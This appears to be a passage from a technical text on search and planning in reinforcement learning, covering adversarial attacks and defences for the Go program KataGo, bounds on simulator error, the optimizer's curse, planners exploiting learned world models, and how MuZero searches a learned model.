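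The attacker played about a million games against KataGo, whose network was frozen, and learned only from its own moves. It also used MCTS, but where AlphaZero's search assumes the opponent plays as AlphaZero does, the attacker's search used a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to the strongest one, with up to 131,072 visits per move.

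An early attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The attack worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search, but in only 15% when it searched with 8 visits, and it no longer worked at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,600 games against it. But in some positions where neither side should touch a particular corner, the rule forced KataGo to play there and lose its stones. Another attacker learned to set up these positions.

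The main attack was much more robust. The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured all of it. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is already superhuman at a little over 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%. KataGo also had to run 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish those games, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits.

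The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, after over 2,300 games on a public Go server. A novice on the research team also beat it. So KataGo's superhuman strength against ordinary opponents did not guarantee good play in the worst case, even though its simulator was exact and it was playing the game it had trained to win.

The adversary had an unusual advantage because it trained against a frozen version of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its defeats. A human professional would surely have noticed the trick after a few games. These win rates also can't be read as accident rates, because the terrain a robot crosses isn't chosen to exploit its mistakes. They do show that KataGo's network had a severe blind spot that more than 50 million training games had failed to remove.

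Other programs had the same blind spot. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on the server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free moves at the start. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat those programs.

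### Why more search helped so little

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. The network misevaluated the whole family of positions that contained the ring. The search takes its scores from the same network, so more visits mostly added more wrong scores to the average. The error disappears only along lines that the search follows all the way to the capture, where the rules determine the result.

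Those lines were long. KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average 6.4 moves before the capture at low search, and 8.4 moves before it at 10 million visits. Wang and colleagues think the attacker had learned to set traps further ahead by training against stronger opponents. KataGo's search also had little to direct it toward the moves that would have saved the game, because its network rated nearly every move as winning.

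They also checked individual positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in eight of ten positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits. It still chose a losing move in all five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, even after searching for 1 billion visits.

The extra search was inefficient by a rough Elo comparison. Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, cut the attacker's advantage from about 620 Elo points to about 160. Wang and colleagues estimate that in ordinary play, an earlier KataGo network gains over 800 points from 50 times as much search.

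Even this modest gain may overstate how much better KataGo judged the ring. The attacker predicted KataGo's moves from the network alone, without search, and those predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. An older version of the attacker won every game when it simulated KataGo's full search, but doing so at high visit counts took too much compute. So search may have helped partly by making KataGo harder to predict. The test positions are better evidence that search improves judgement, since no attacker chose KataGo's visit count or answered its moves.

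### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others. They trained fresh attackers against each defended program:

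| Defended program | Attacker | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many capturable stones | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
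| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring after opening passes | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 visits |

Wu's defence worked well against attacks he already had examples of. After he added positions from the retrained ring attack to KataGo's training, the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then produced the larger-ring attack by retraining an older attacker for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. They also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rule against repeating a position kept it from recapturing. That attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search.

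For their own defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on, yet the final attacker still beat the final KataGo. All the attackers used some form of ring. The differences between the rings hardly matter to a human, because the same simple capture defeats them all, but KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately. The training also weakened KataGo in ordinary play, and the defended version lost 66% of its games against the original network.

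The remaining defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at a superhuman level at 65,536 visits, but a retrained ring attacker won 78% of games against it. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never have its blind spots exposed. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

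Every attacker in the table still won less often when the defended program searched more, and two of them rarely won at 4,096 visits. But it is hard to predict which attacks more search will stop. Tseng and colleagues trained the final attacker and the larger-ring attacker against at most 1,024 visits, and both kept winning at 65,536, while other attackers with similar training did not. The team suggests that the amount of training or its starting point might explain the difference, though neither explanation fits all the cases.

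The attackers kept winning, but training them over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Repairing a known weakness took relatively little computation, and the attackers won partly because each defended program stayed fixed while they looked for the next weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them, or letting the program keep learning while it is in use.

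## How an error in the simulator changes the chosen action

KataGo had an exact simulator but lost to the ring attack because its network misevaluated the positions that the search reached. When the simulator is wrong, more search doesn't correct the error and sometimes makes the decision worse.

### The ledge with the wrong slip rate

Suppose the robot's simulator uses a 1% chance of slipping per step, but the rock is wet and the real chance is 5%. In the simulator the short route is worth 15.3, so the planner chooses it over the long route, which is worth 10. In reality the probability of a fall is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%, and the short route is worth −2.3. On average, each trip along the ledge therefore scores 12.3 points less than walking round.

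Each simulated trip scores either 20 or −100, and these scores have a standard deviation of about 23. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample average and the simulator's true value, is 2.3 after 100 trips and 0.23 after 10,000. But in both cases the average is around 15.3, which is 17.5 points too high.

Extra simulations also remove the planner's chance of being right by accident. A small sample sometimes contains more falls than the simulator's odds would suggest, and the planner then takes the long route:

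| Simulated trips along the ledge | Standard error | Chance of choosing the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 | 33% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | practically zero |

The table shows that a small standard error is not evidence of a safe decision, because it measures only search error. Searching less is not a remedy, since it would help only if a search mistake happened to lead to a better action.

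### How wrong the values can be

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real environment. In its simplest form, the rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The transition error in a state is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the simulated and real probabilities. For example, a simulator that moves 1% of the probability from one outcome to another has an error of 0.02, because one outcome gains 0.01 and the other loses 0.01. The lemma assumes that this error is at most e in every state.

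Take a fixed policy, and write V for its real value, V̂ for its value in the simulator, and P and P̂ for the real and simulated probabilities of the next state s′. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of what follows:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward and leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V̂(s′)

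The first sum is an average of the value errors one step later, so it can't exceed D, the largest value error in any state. The second sum is the damage from using the wrong odds for a single step. Since the differences in probability add up to zero, only the distance of each value from the middle of the range matters, and that is at most 1/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum is therefore at most e/(2(1 − γ)). Together these give D ≤ γD + γe/(2(1 − γ)), and solving for D gives

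D ≤ γe / (2(1 − γ)²)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because one wrong transition can change the whole future, and because a wrong transition can happen at every step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this counts some of the damage more than once. If the simulated and the real future have already diverged, they can't diverge again. At each step the two agree on at least a share 1 − e/2 of the probability, so after t steps they still agree on at least (1 − e/2)^t. Following this overlap gives a smaller bound:

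D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2))

With e = 0.02, the two bounds are:

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

With γ = 0.99, the original lemma is almost uninformative, because no value error could exceed 100. If a simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, even the better bound allows a value error of about half the maximum possible return.

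These are worst cases. Most simulators do better, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and confusing two equally good states does no harm. But Lobel and Parr also prove, with a two-state example, that their bound is the best possible. In one environment, a system in the good state earns a reward of 1 per step and stays there forever. In the other, it has a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a state that earns nothing. An accident has the same structure, with a small probability per step of something that can't be undone.

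The ledge example is close to this worst case. Its transition error is 0.08, so the simulator and the real environment agree on 96% of the probability at each step. With four steps and outcomes between −100 and 20, the value error can be at most 120 × (1 − 0.96^4), or 18.1, by the overlap argument, and the actual error is 17.5.

The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but a planner chooses between policies. In the worst case, the simulator's value is D too low for the best policy and D too high for the chosen one, so the planner loses at most 2D by choosing the wrong policy. In the ledge example, the simulator is wrong only about the short route. The loss of 12.3 is the true difference in value between the two routes, and the value error had to be larger than that for the short route to score higher in the simulator.

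### Predictions built on predictions

The simulation lemma uses the same error bound for every step, but learned models are usually less accurate later in a simulated future. To look ten steps ahead, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. If a predicted state could never occur in reality, the training data contained nothing like it, and the next prediction is close to a guess.

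*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) demonstrates this with a simple video game. A spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone, and an image with a bullseye in the middle doesn't show which way the bullseye is moving. The model can't reliably predict the bullseye's next position, but it can predict everything else perfectly. This flaw looks minor because the player can still score by hitting the targets anywhere.

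In Talvitie's example, the model with the lowest possible one-step error is nearly useless for planning. Its first mistake about a bullseye produces an image that the game would never show. From that image it makes further mistakes, and within a few steps the targets tend to disappear. Talvitie describes another model that makes the same errors on real images but makes sensible predictions from impossible ones, and a planner can use it. The two models have the same one-step accuracy, which is the usual measure of a learned model.

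Talvitie had proposed a remedy in 2014 called Hallucinated Replay, which trains the model to predict the real next state from its own mistaken predictions. The later analysis shows that in a deterministic environment, the training error this method minimises is more closely tied to planning performance than one-step error is. When outcomes involve chance, the method can penalise correct predictions. For example, if a real coin lands heads and the simulated coin lands tails, even a perfect model is penalised for predicting that the simulated coin will stay tails.

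A planner can also use the values of impossible states to update the values of real ones. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, propose that this misleads the policy, which they call the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis. They compared four designs for background planning, which happens between decisions. Three of the designs adjusted the values of real states towards those of simulated states, and the experiments supported the hypothesis. MCTS does something similar within a single decision, because backpropagation uses a simulated leaf's score to update the value of the real state at the root.

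Errors don't always grow, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, relates their growth to a number L, which measures how much one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. If each prediction adds an error of at most ε, the total after H steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With L = 1.1, this comes to 57ε after 20 steps and about 1,160ε after 50. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 10ε, because the system shrinks earlier errors at every step.

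Experiments support this. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks on simple artificial systems whose stability they could set, on simulated robots, and on data from a real quadcopter and a walking robot. Stability had the strongest effect on how prediction errors grew. In stable artificial systems the error soon levelled off, while in truly unstable ones it grew too fast to plot. Random noise made predictions less accurate overall but didn't make errors grow faster. In most cases where the error levelled off, the predictions had already become useless for control.

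Recent models can still carry an error from one step to the next. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tests models that predict how a situation described in text will develop. When the researchers inserted a made-up fact into the state, step-by-step prediction carried it forward, but its effect faded in a method that doesn't feed predicted states back in.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of a learned model that guides an agent through a door between two rooms. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better when the goal was 25 frames away. When it was 100 frames away, success ranged from 14% to 80%, and the least accurate version did best. The other two left the agent farther from the goal than random actions did. Each version was trained only once,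 so the exact figures could be partly due to chance, but the results fit Talvitie's argument that one-step accuracy is a poor guide to long plans.

### The optimizer's curse

The errors discussed so far do not depend on what the planner does. But a planner picks the option with the highest estimate from many, so it is likely to pick one whose value the simulator overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased.

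Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. This overestimate grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 for 10 options and 2.5 for 100, according to the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022).

The overestimate is smaller when the options truly differ in value. According to Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007), if the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate falls to 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

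When all options are equally good, the curse inflates the estimate for the chosen option but does no harm, because no other option would have been better. It does harm when the simulator is less accurate for some options than for others. Suppose a robot can take any of ten familiar routes, each worth 10, or ten unfamiliar routes, each worth 0. The simulator's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar routes and 10 for the unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest estimate will be about 11.5 among the familiar routes and about 15.4 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will choose an unfamiliar route nearly three-quarters of the time and lose 10 points whenever it does.

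Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to move unreliable estimates further. In this example the routes' true values average 5, with a standard deviation of 5. An unfamiliar route rated at 15.4 then drops to about 7, while a familiar one rated at 11.5 drops only to about 11.3, so the robot takes the familiar route. The calculation is easy once someone knows how large the errors are, but for a learned model that is usually difficult to find out.

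Coulom's Go program had a similar problem when it took the maximum of a few noisy results. That noise came from sampling, so more simulations averaged it out. More simulations don't correct a wrong slip rate, and a longer search may compare more routes and so find more overrated ones.

### What happens when planners search harder

Several studies from November 2026 tested whether more search leads planners to exploit errors in their simulators. Most used learned models that predict future camera images in a compressed form. The studies used planners other than MCTS. A common one, the cross-entropy method, samples hundreds of action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, samples new sequences around them, and repeats. MCTS also concentrates its search on actions that score well, so it should be vulnerable to the same problem, though perhaps to a different degree.

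Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, stopped the planner after every round and carried out its current plan. In one task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall. The plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted outcome kept improving. The model's training data included position labels that disagreed with the images, and the search had found plans that exploited this mismatch. After the model was retrained on corrected labels, success reached 82%.

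This was one of the worst of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a milder pattern in a simulated maze. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps of optimisation and had risen to 23.4 after ninety, although the model's own score continued to improve.

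Other failures come from searching too little. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these from model errors by taking tasks with a known solution and checking how the planner scored it. If the known solution scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search had missed it. Otherwise, the model had overrated a bad plan.

In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, 17 of 20 failures were of the first kind. Searching four times as many candidates raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures were of the second kind. The larger search improved the predicted outcome in 108 of these 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a different model on the same tasks, successes rose from 27 to 34 with more search, which could be chance.

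Jia and colleagues then stored the model's numbers less precisely, keeping the block-pushing task and the planner the same. The share of failures caused by overrated plans rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. This is probably the clearest evidence that the model's accuracy determines whether more search helps, since nothing else differed.

A poor search can also make a good model look bad. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) replaced the standard planner with one that chose a single action for each block of five steps, rather than five independent actions. With the same models and the same amount of computation, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials. At least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without a better model, and allowing for chance lowers that minimum to 38%. Some of these failures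 may have come from plans that the model overrated and the new planner did not consider, so the result is compatible with those of Tian and colleagues.

A stronger optimiser doesn't always exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns for several planners steering a simulated robot. All of them overestimated their returns by about 2 points. Combining a gradient-based optimiser with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone. The overestimate probably arose mostly because the researchers trained the value function in a way that favoured high outcomes.

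### Why looking less far ahead can help

The bound from Sikchi and colleagues suggests that a planner depends more on its model the further ahead it looks. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) measured this effect in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using a perfect planner to exclude search error.

They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. For each problem they collected random experience, ranging from 5 to 50 trips of 10 steps each, and built a simulator by counting what had followed each action. They then found the best policy in that simulator for various discount factors between 0 and 0.99, and measured how well each policy did in the real problem using the true factor.

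As the planning discount factor increased, losses fell and then rose again, so planning with the true discount factor was not the best choice. Even with the most data, the best factor averaged less than about 0.65, which is a horizon of under three steps by the usual conversion, 1/(1 − γ). The best factor increased as more data improved the simulator, both on average and in almost every individual problem.

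Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities are. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on those probabilities. With 10 states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best once γ is high enough. A simulator built from little data gets the probabilities somewhat wrong, and the more policies that could be best, the more likely a bad one among them will look best. This is much like the optimizer's curse, with whole policies as the options.

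Their bound on the loss has two parts, which pull in opposite directions:

R × [1/(1 − γ_true) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAK/δ) / 2n)

R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and K is the number of policies that could be best at the planning discount factor γ. The simulator is built from n samples of each action in each state, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first part of the bound is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as γ rises. The second part is the loss from relying on the simulator. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the second part's leading factor by 25, before counting the growth in K. More data makes the second part smaller.

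They also ran UCT on a benchmark problem with an accurate simulator. A medium search depth scored best at 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. A search tree built from few samples is itself a rough model of the problem, so searching too deep lowers the score even when the simulator is accurate, much as it does with an inaccurate one.

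The best horizon depends on the amount of data. Jiang and colleagues suggest setting part of the data aside, planning with the rest at several discount factors, and keeping the discount factor whose policy does best on the part set aside. In their tests, this method came close to the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data.

The horizon that gives the best average reward, which is what Jiang and colleagues measured, may be too short to reveal a danger. The aircraft in *Online Planning* needed at least 20 seconds of warning, however poor the predictions were at that range. On the ledge, a robot that looks two steps ahead would see about half of the risk of falling and none of the reward for arriving. If the harm lies further ahead than the simulator can usefully predict, the engineers need a better simulator or a separate way to estimate the danger.

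### When a wrong simulator does no harm

An error in the simulator changes the decision only if it changes which action scores best. Jia and colleagues point out that an error shared by all the candidate actions doesn't change the choice. For example, a simulator that overrates every route by 5 points leads to the same decision as an exact one.

Unequal errors can also be harmless if the gap between the options is large enough. Suppose the real slip probability on the ledge is 2% instead of 5%. The simulator still uses 1%, so it values the short route at 15.3 instead of 10.7, but the short route is still better than the long route, which is worth 10. If the simulator uses 2.1% and the real probability is 2.2%, the error is smaller but reverses the ranking. The wrong choice loses only 0.2 points on average, because the two routes are almost equally good.

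This reasoning depends on the planner's goal. A slip probability of 2% doesn't change which action has the best average outcome, but it raises the chance of a fall from 3.9% to 7.8%. If the robot must keep that chance below 5%, the simulator's error makes it break the limit.

Replanning can also correct an error before it does much damage. In the trials by Yin and colleagues, the standard planner made up to three plans per task, carrying out each one before making the next. On two navigation tasks, it failed in 179 of 600 trials after the first plan, but in only 33 after the third. Replanning helped much less on the block-pushing task, where failures with one model fell only from 23 to 19 out of 150.

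Observing the real state again removes errors that have built up in the predicted state, but it doesn't correct the simulator. After a robot takes one safe step along the wet ledge, its position estimate is exact, but its simulator still uses a slip probability of 1%, so it will continue. The safe step is little evidence that the simulator is wrong, because it had a 95% chance of happening even at the true slip rate of 5%.

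Suppose instead that the first step reveals how slippery the rock is, and that the robot can then return safely and still collect 10 on the long route. It will turn back, because the three remaining steps are worth only about 2.9. Setting out along the ledge is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. This is better than the −2.3 for continuing along the ledge whatever the first step reveals, but still worse than the 10 for avoiding the ledge entirely. The remaining loss comes from the risk of falling on the first step, before the robot learns how slippery the rock is.

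## Search inside a learned model

Nobody can write down exact rules for how a robot will move on a wet hillside, as they can for Go, so the robot has to plan with a simulator learned from experience. DeepMind's MuZero showed in 2019 that tree search can work well with such a simulator. MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without access to their rules, and in Go it became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, which had the rules. Later studies found that its learned model is accurate mainly for actions the program already tends to take.

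### How MuZero works

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replace the rules of the game with three neural networks:

1. The representation network turns what the program has observed, such as the Go board or the Atari screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and produces a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
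3. The prediction network takes a hidden state and produces a policy prior and a value.

To choose an action, MuZero encodes the current situation once, at the root of the tree. The search then runs much as in AlphaZero, except that MuZero creates each new node with the dynamics network instead of the rules. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

For training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and encodes its starting point. It then applies the dynamics network five times, using the actions from the recording, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened:

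- The target for the reward is the reward that the program received.
- The target for the value is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the discounted reward over the next several steps, plus the search's own estimate of what follows.
- The targets for the policy prior are the search's visit shares, as in AlphaGo Zero.

The program adjusts all the networks together to reduce the total error. This total doesn't measure how well the hidden state matches the next screen, so MuZero never has to predict the screen. If the colour of the background has no effect on the score, the hidden state can leave it out. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game either, as long as it leads to the right rewards, values and action probabilities.

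In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but with its learned model it played as well as AlphaZero did with the exact rules, even when both searched for 10 seconds per move. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate there. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior without search.

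### Value equivalence

A model that ignores much of the environment can still be good enough for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, make this precise. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies if

V̂(s) = V(s)

for every state s and every policy in the set, where V̂ is the policy's value in the model and V is its value in the real environment. The transitions themselves can be wrong as long as the errors balance out. In a small world of four rooms, one such model included diagonal moves that the real environment did not allow.

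Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is value equivalent for every deterministic policy, meaning every rule that always picks the same action in the same state, then the best policy in the model is also best in the real environment. The guarantee can fail if even one such policy is left out, because that policy may be the only best one and the model may give it too low a value.

Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, MuZero's training pushes the model towards value equivalence for only one policy, the one the program currently follows. When they also trained the model on the values of past policies, Atari scores improved slightly.

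Even perfect value equivalence preserves only average rewards. With a slip probability of 1%, the short route along the ledge is worth 15.3 on average. A model in which that route always earns exactly 15.3 has the right value but contains no falls. MuZero could easily learn such a model, since its dynamics network produces only one next state for each action. A planner that maximises the average would still choose correctly, but a planner that has to keep the risk of a fall below 1% could not calculate that risk from the model. A person inspecting the plan could not find the danger either. The designers could train the model to predict the probability of a fall as an extra output, but they would need to know beforehand which accidents to include.

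### How accurate the learned model is

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence in practice. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For states that the agents had reached, they then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the sequence actually earned.

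The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact one or a few steps ahead, but the error grew steadily with the horizon. The tests went up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same horizons used in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

The learned model was less accurate for behaviour unlike the agent's own. He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to take them. The less likely the sequence, the larger the model's error, in all three games and throughout training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave large errors when used to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies. If a model doesn't assign a higher value to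 a better policy, searching the model more deeply is unlikely to find that policy.

One experiment removed the other learned parts from the search to test how much the model could contribute by itself. Random rollouts in the model replaced the value network at the leaves, and a uniform prior, which gives every action equal probability, replaced the policy prior. With the learned model, this "free search" worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The gap between free search and guided search closed quickly as simulations increased when the search used the true model, but not when it used the learned one.

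Putting the policy prior back helped. With enough simulations, guided search in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than with the true model. In Breakout it never beat the prior. These tests still used rollouts instead of the value network, so they measure what the model adds. The complete MuZero agent did better than its policy prior throughout training in all three games.

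The three games are deterministic and show the agent everything relevant, which is the setting MuZero was designed for. He and colleagues don't test random outcomes, such as slips on a ledge, which would probably be harder for a model that predicts only one next state per action. They also warn that their conclusions may not carry over to other methods, especially those that train the model on additional targets.

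### What the policy prior does

In MuZero, the policy prior saves time and also helps keep the search to situations covered by the model's training data, because the prior learns to imitate the agent's own behaviour, which produced that data. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the model's predictions were more accurate along the paths explored by a search guided by the prior than along those explored by a search without it.

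This effect can be strong under the PUCT rule. Suppose there are two actions, values run from 0 to 1, an untried action counts as 0, and c is 1.4. The first action averages 0.6, and the second has a prior probability of 5%. The search first tries the second action after about 108 simulations, so it would never try it with the 50 simulations MuZero uses in Atari. If the prior probability were 0.1%, the first try would come after about 186,000 simulations.

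Giving an action a low prior probability steers the search away from it, which helps when the model wrongly rates the action as excellent but makes the agent miss it when the rating is right. This seems to be the central trade-off in searching a learned model. Planning can make good use of the agent's past experience, but it can't move far from past behaviour without relying on predictions based on little data. Random exploration during training can gradually extend the range of situations and actions the model has data on, though a physical system then has to try unfamiliar actions in the real world.

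The prior also doesn't measure whether the model is right. A robot that has crossed the ledge a thousand times in dry weather will have a prior that strongly favours the ledge, even on the first wet day. The protection covers errors caused by a lack of data, but not those caused by a change in the environment. An explicit estimate of the model's uncertainty could in principle cover more cases.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) found that the prior also guards against evaluation error. They replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which tries all actions in order and ignores the prior. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used the true simulator. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations were enough to try each one and take the action with the highest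 value. This did much worse than using the prior with no search. Since the simulator was exact, the errors must have come from the value network, which probably misjudged the results of actions that the agent rarely took.

### Planning in training and at the moment of choice

Hamrick and colleagues also measured where search helps. On eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and 9×9 Go, they trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes. They scored them on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the full program:

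| Use of full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the network better targets and led the agent to more useful experience. Search after training usually added little, though it was important in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. Planning two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results even in Go.

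Increasing search after training to 625 simulations per decision, from the usual number (50 or fewer in most tasks), lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that prediction errors may have built up along the longer simulated paths. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the median by only about 2 points over the usual setting, so model error was not the main limit on scores in most of these tasks.

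This seems to differ from He and colleagues' finding that planning helped substantially throughout training. The tasks differ, and a well-trained policy may already be close to the best one, leaving little for search to improve. A fully trained agent's policy also contains the results of many earlier searches, as AlphaGo Zero's network did.

Tests on familiar tasks may understate the value of planning, since people often want it for situations outside the policy's training. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Search with the true simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below agents trained directly on the kind of maze used in the test.

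Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on unseen levels, where it beat a similar agent without the model-based parts. It did better still with an additional training target, such as reconstructing future images. So predicting observations can help MuZero in new situations, even though it doesn't need to do so. These benefits were smaller when a robot arm had to perform entirely new tasks. Because MuZero planned both during training and when choosing actions in the tests, the comparison doesn't show how much planning at the moment of choice contributed.

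### World models for robots

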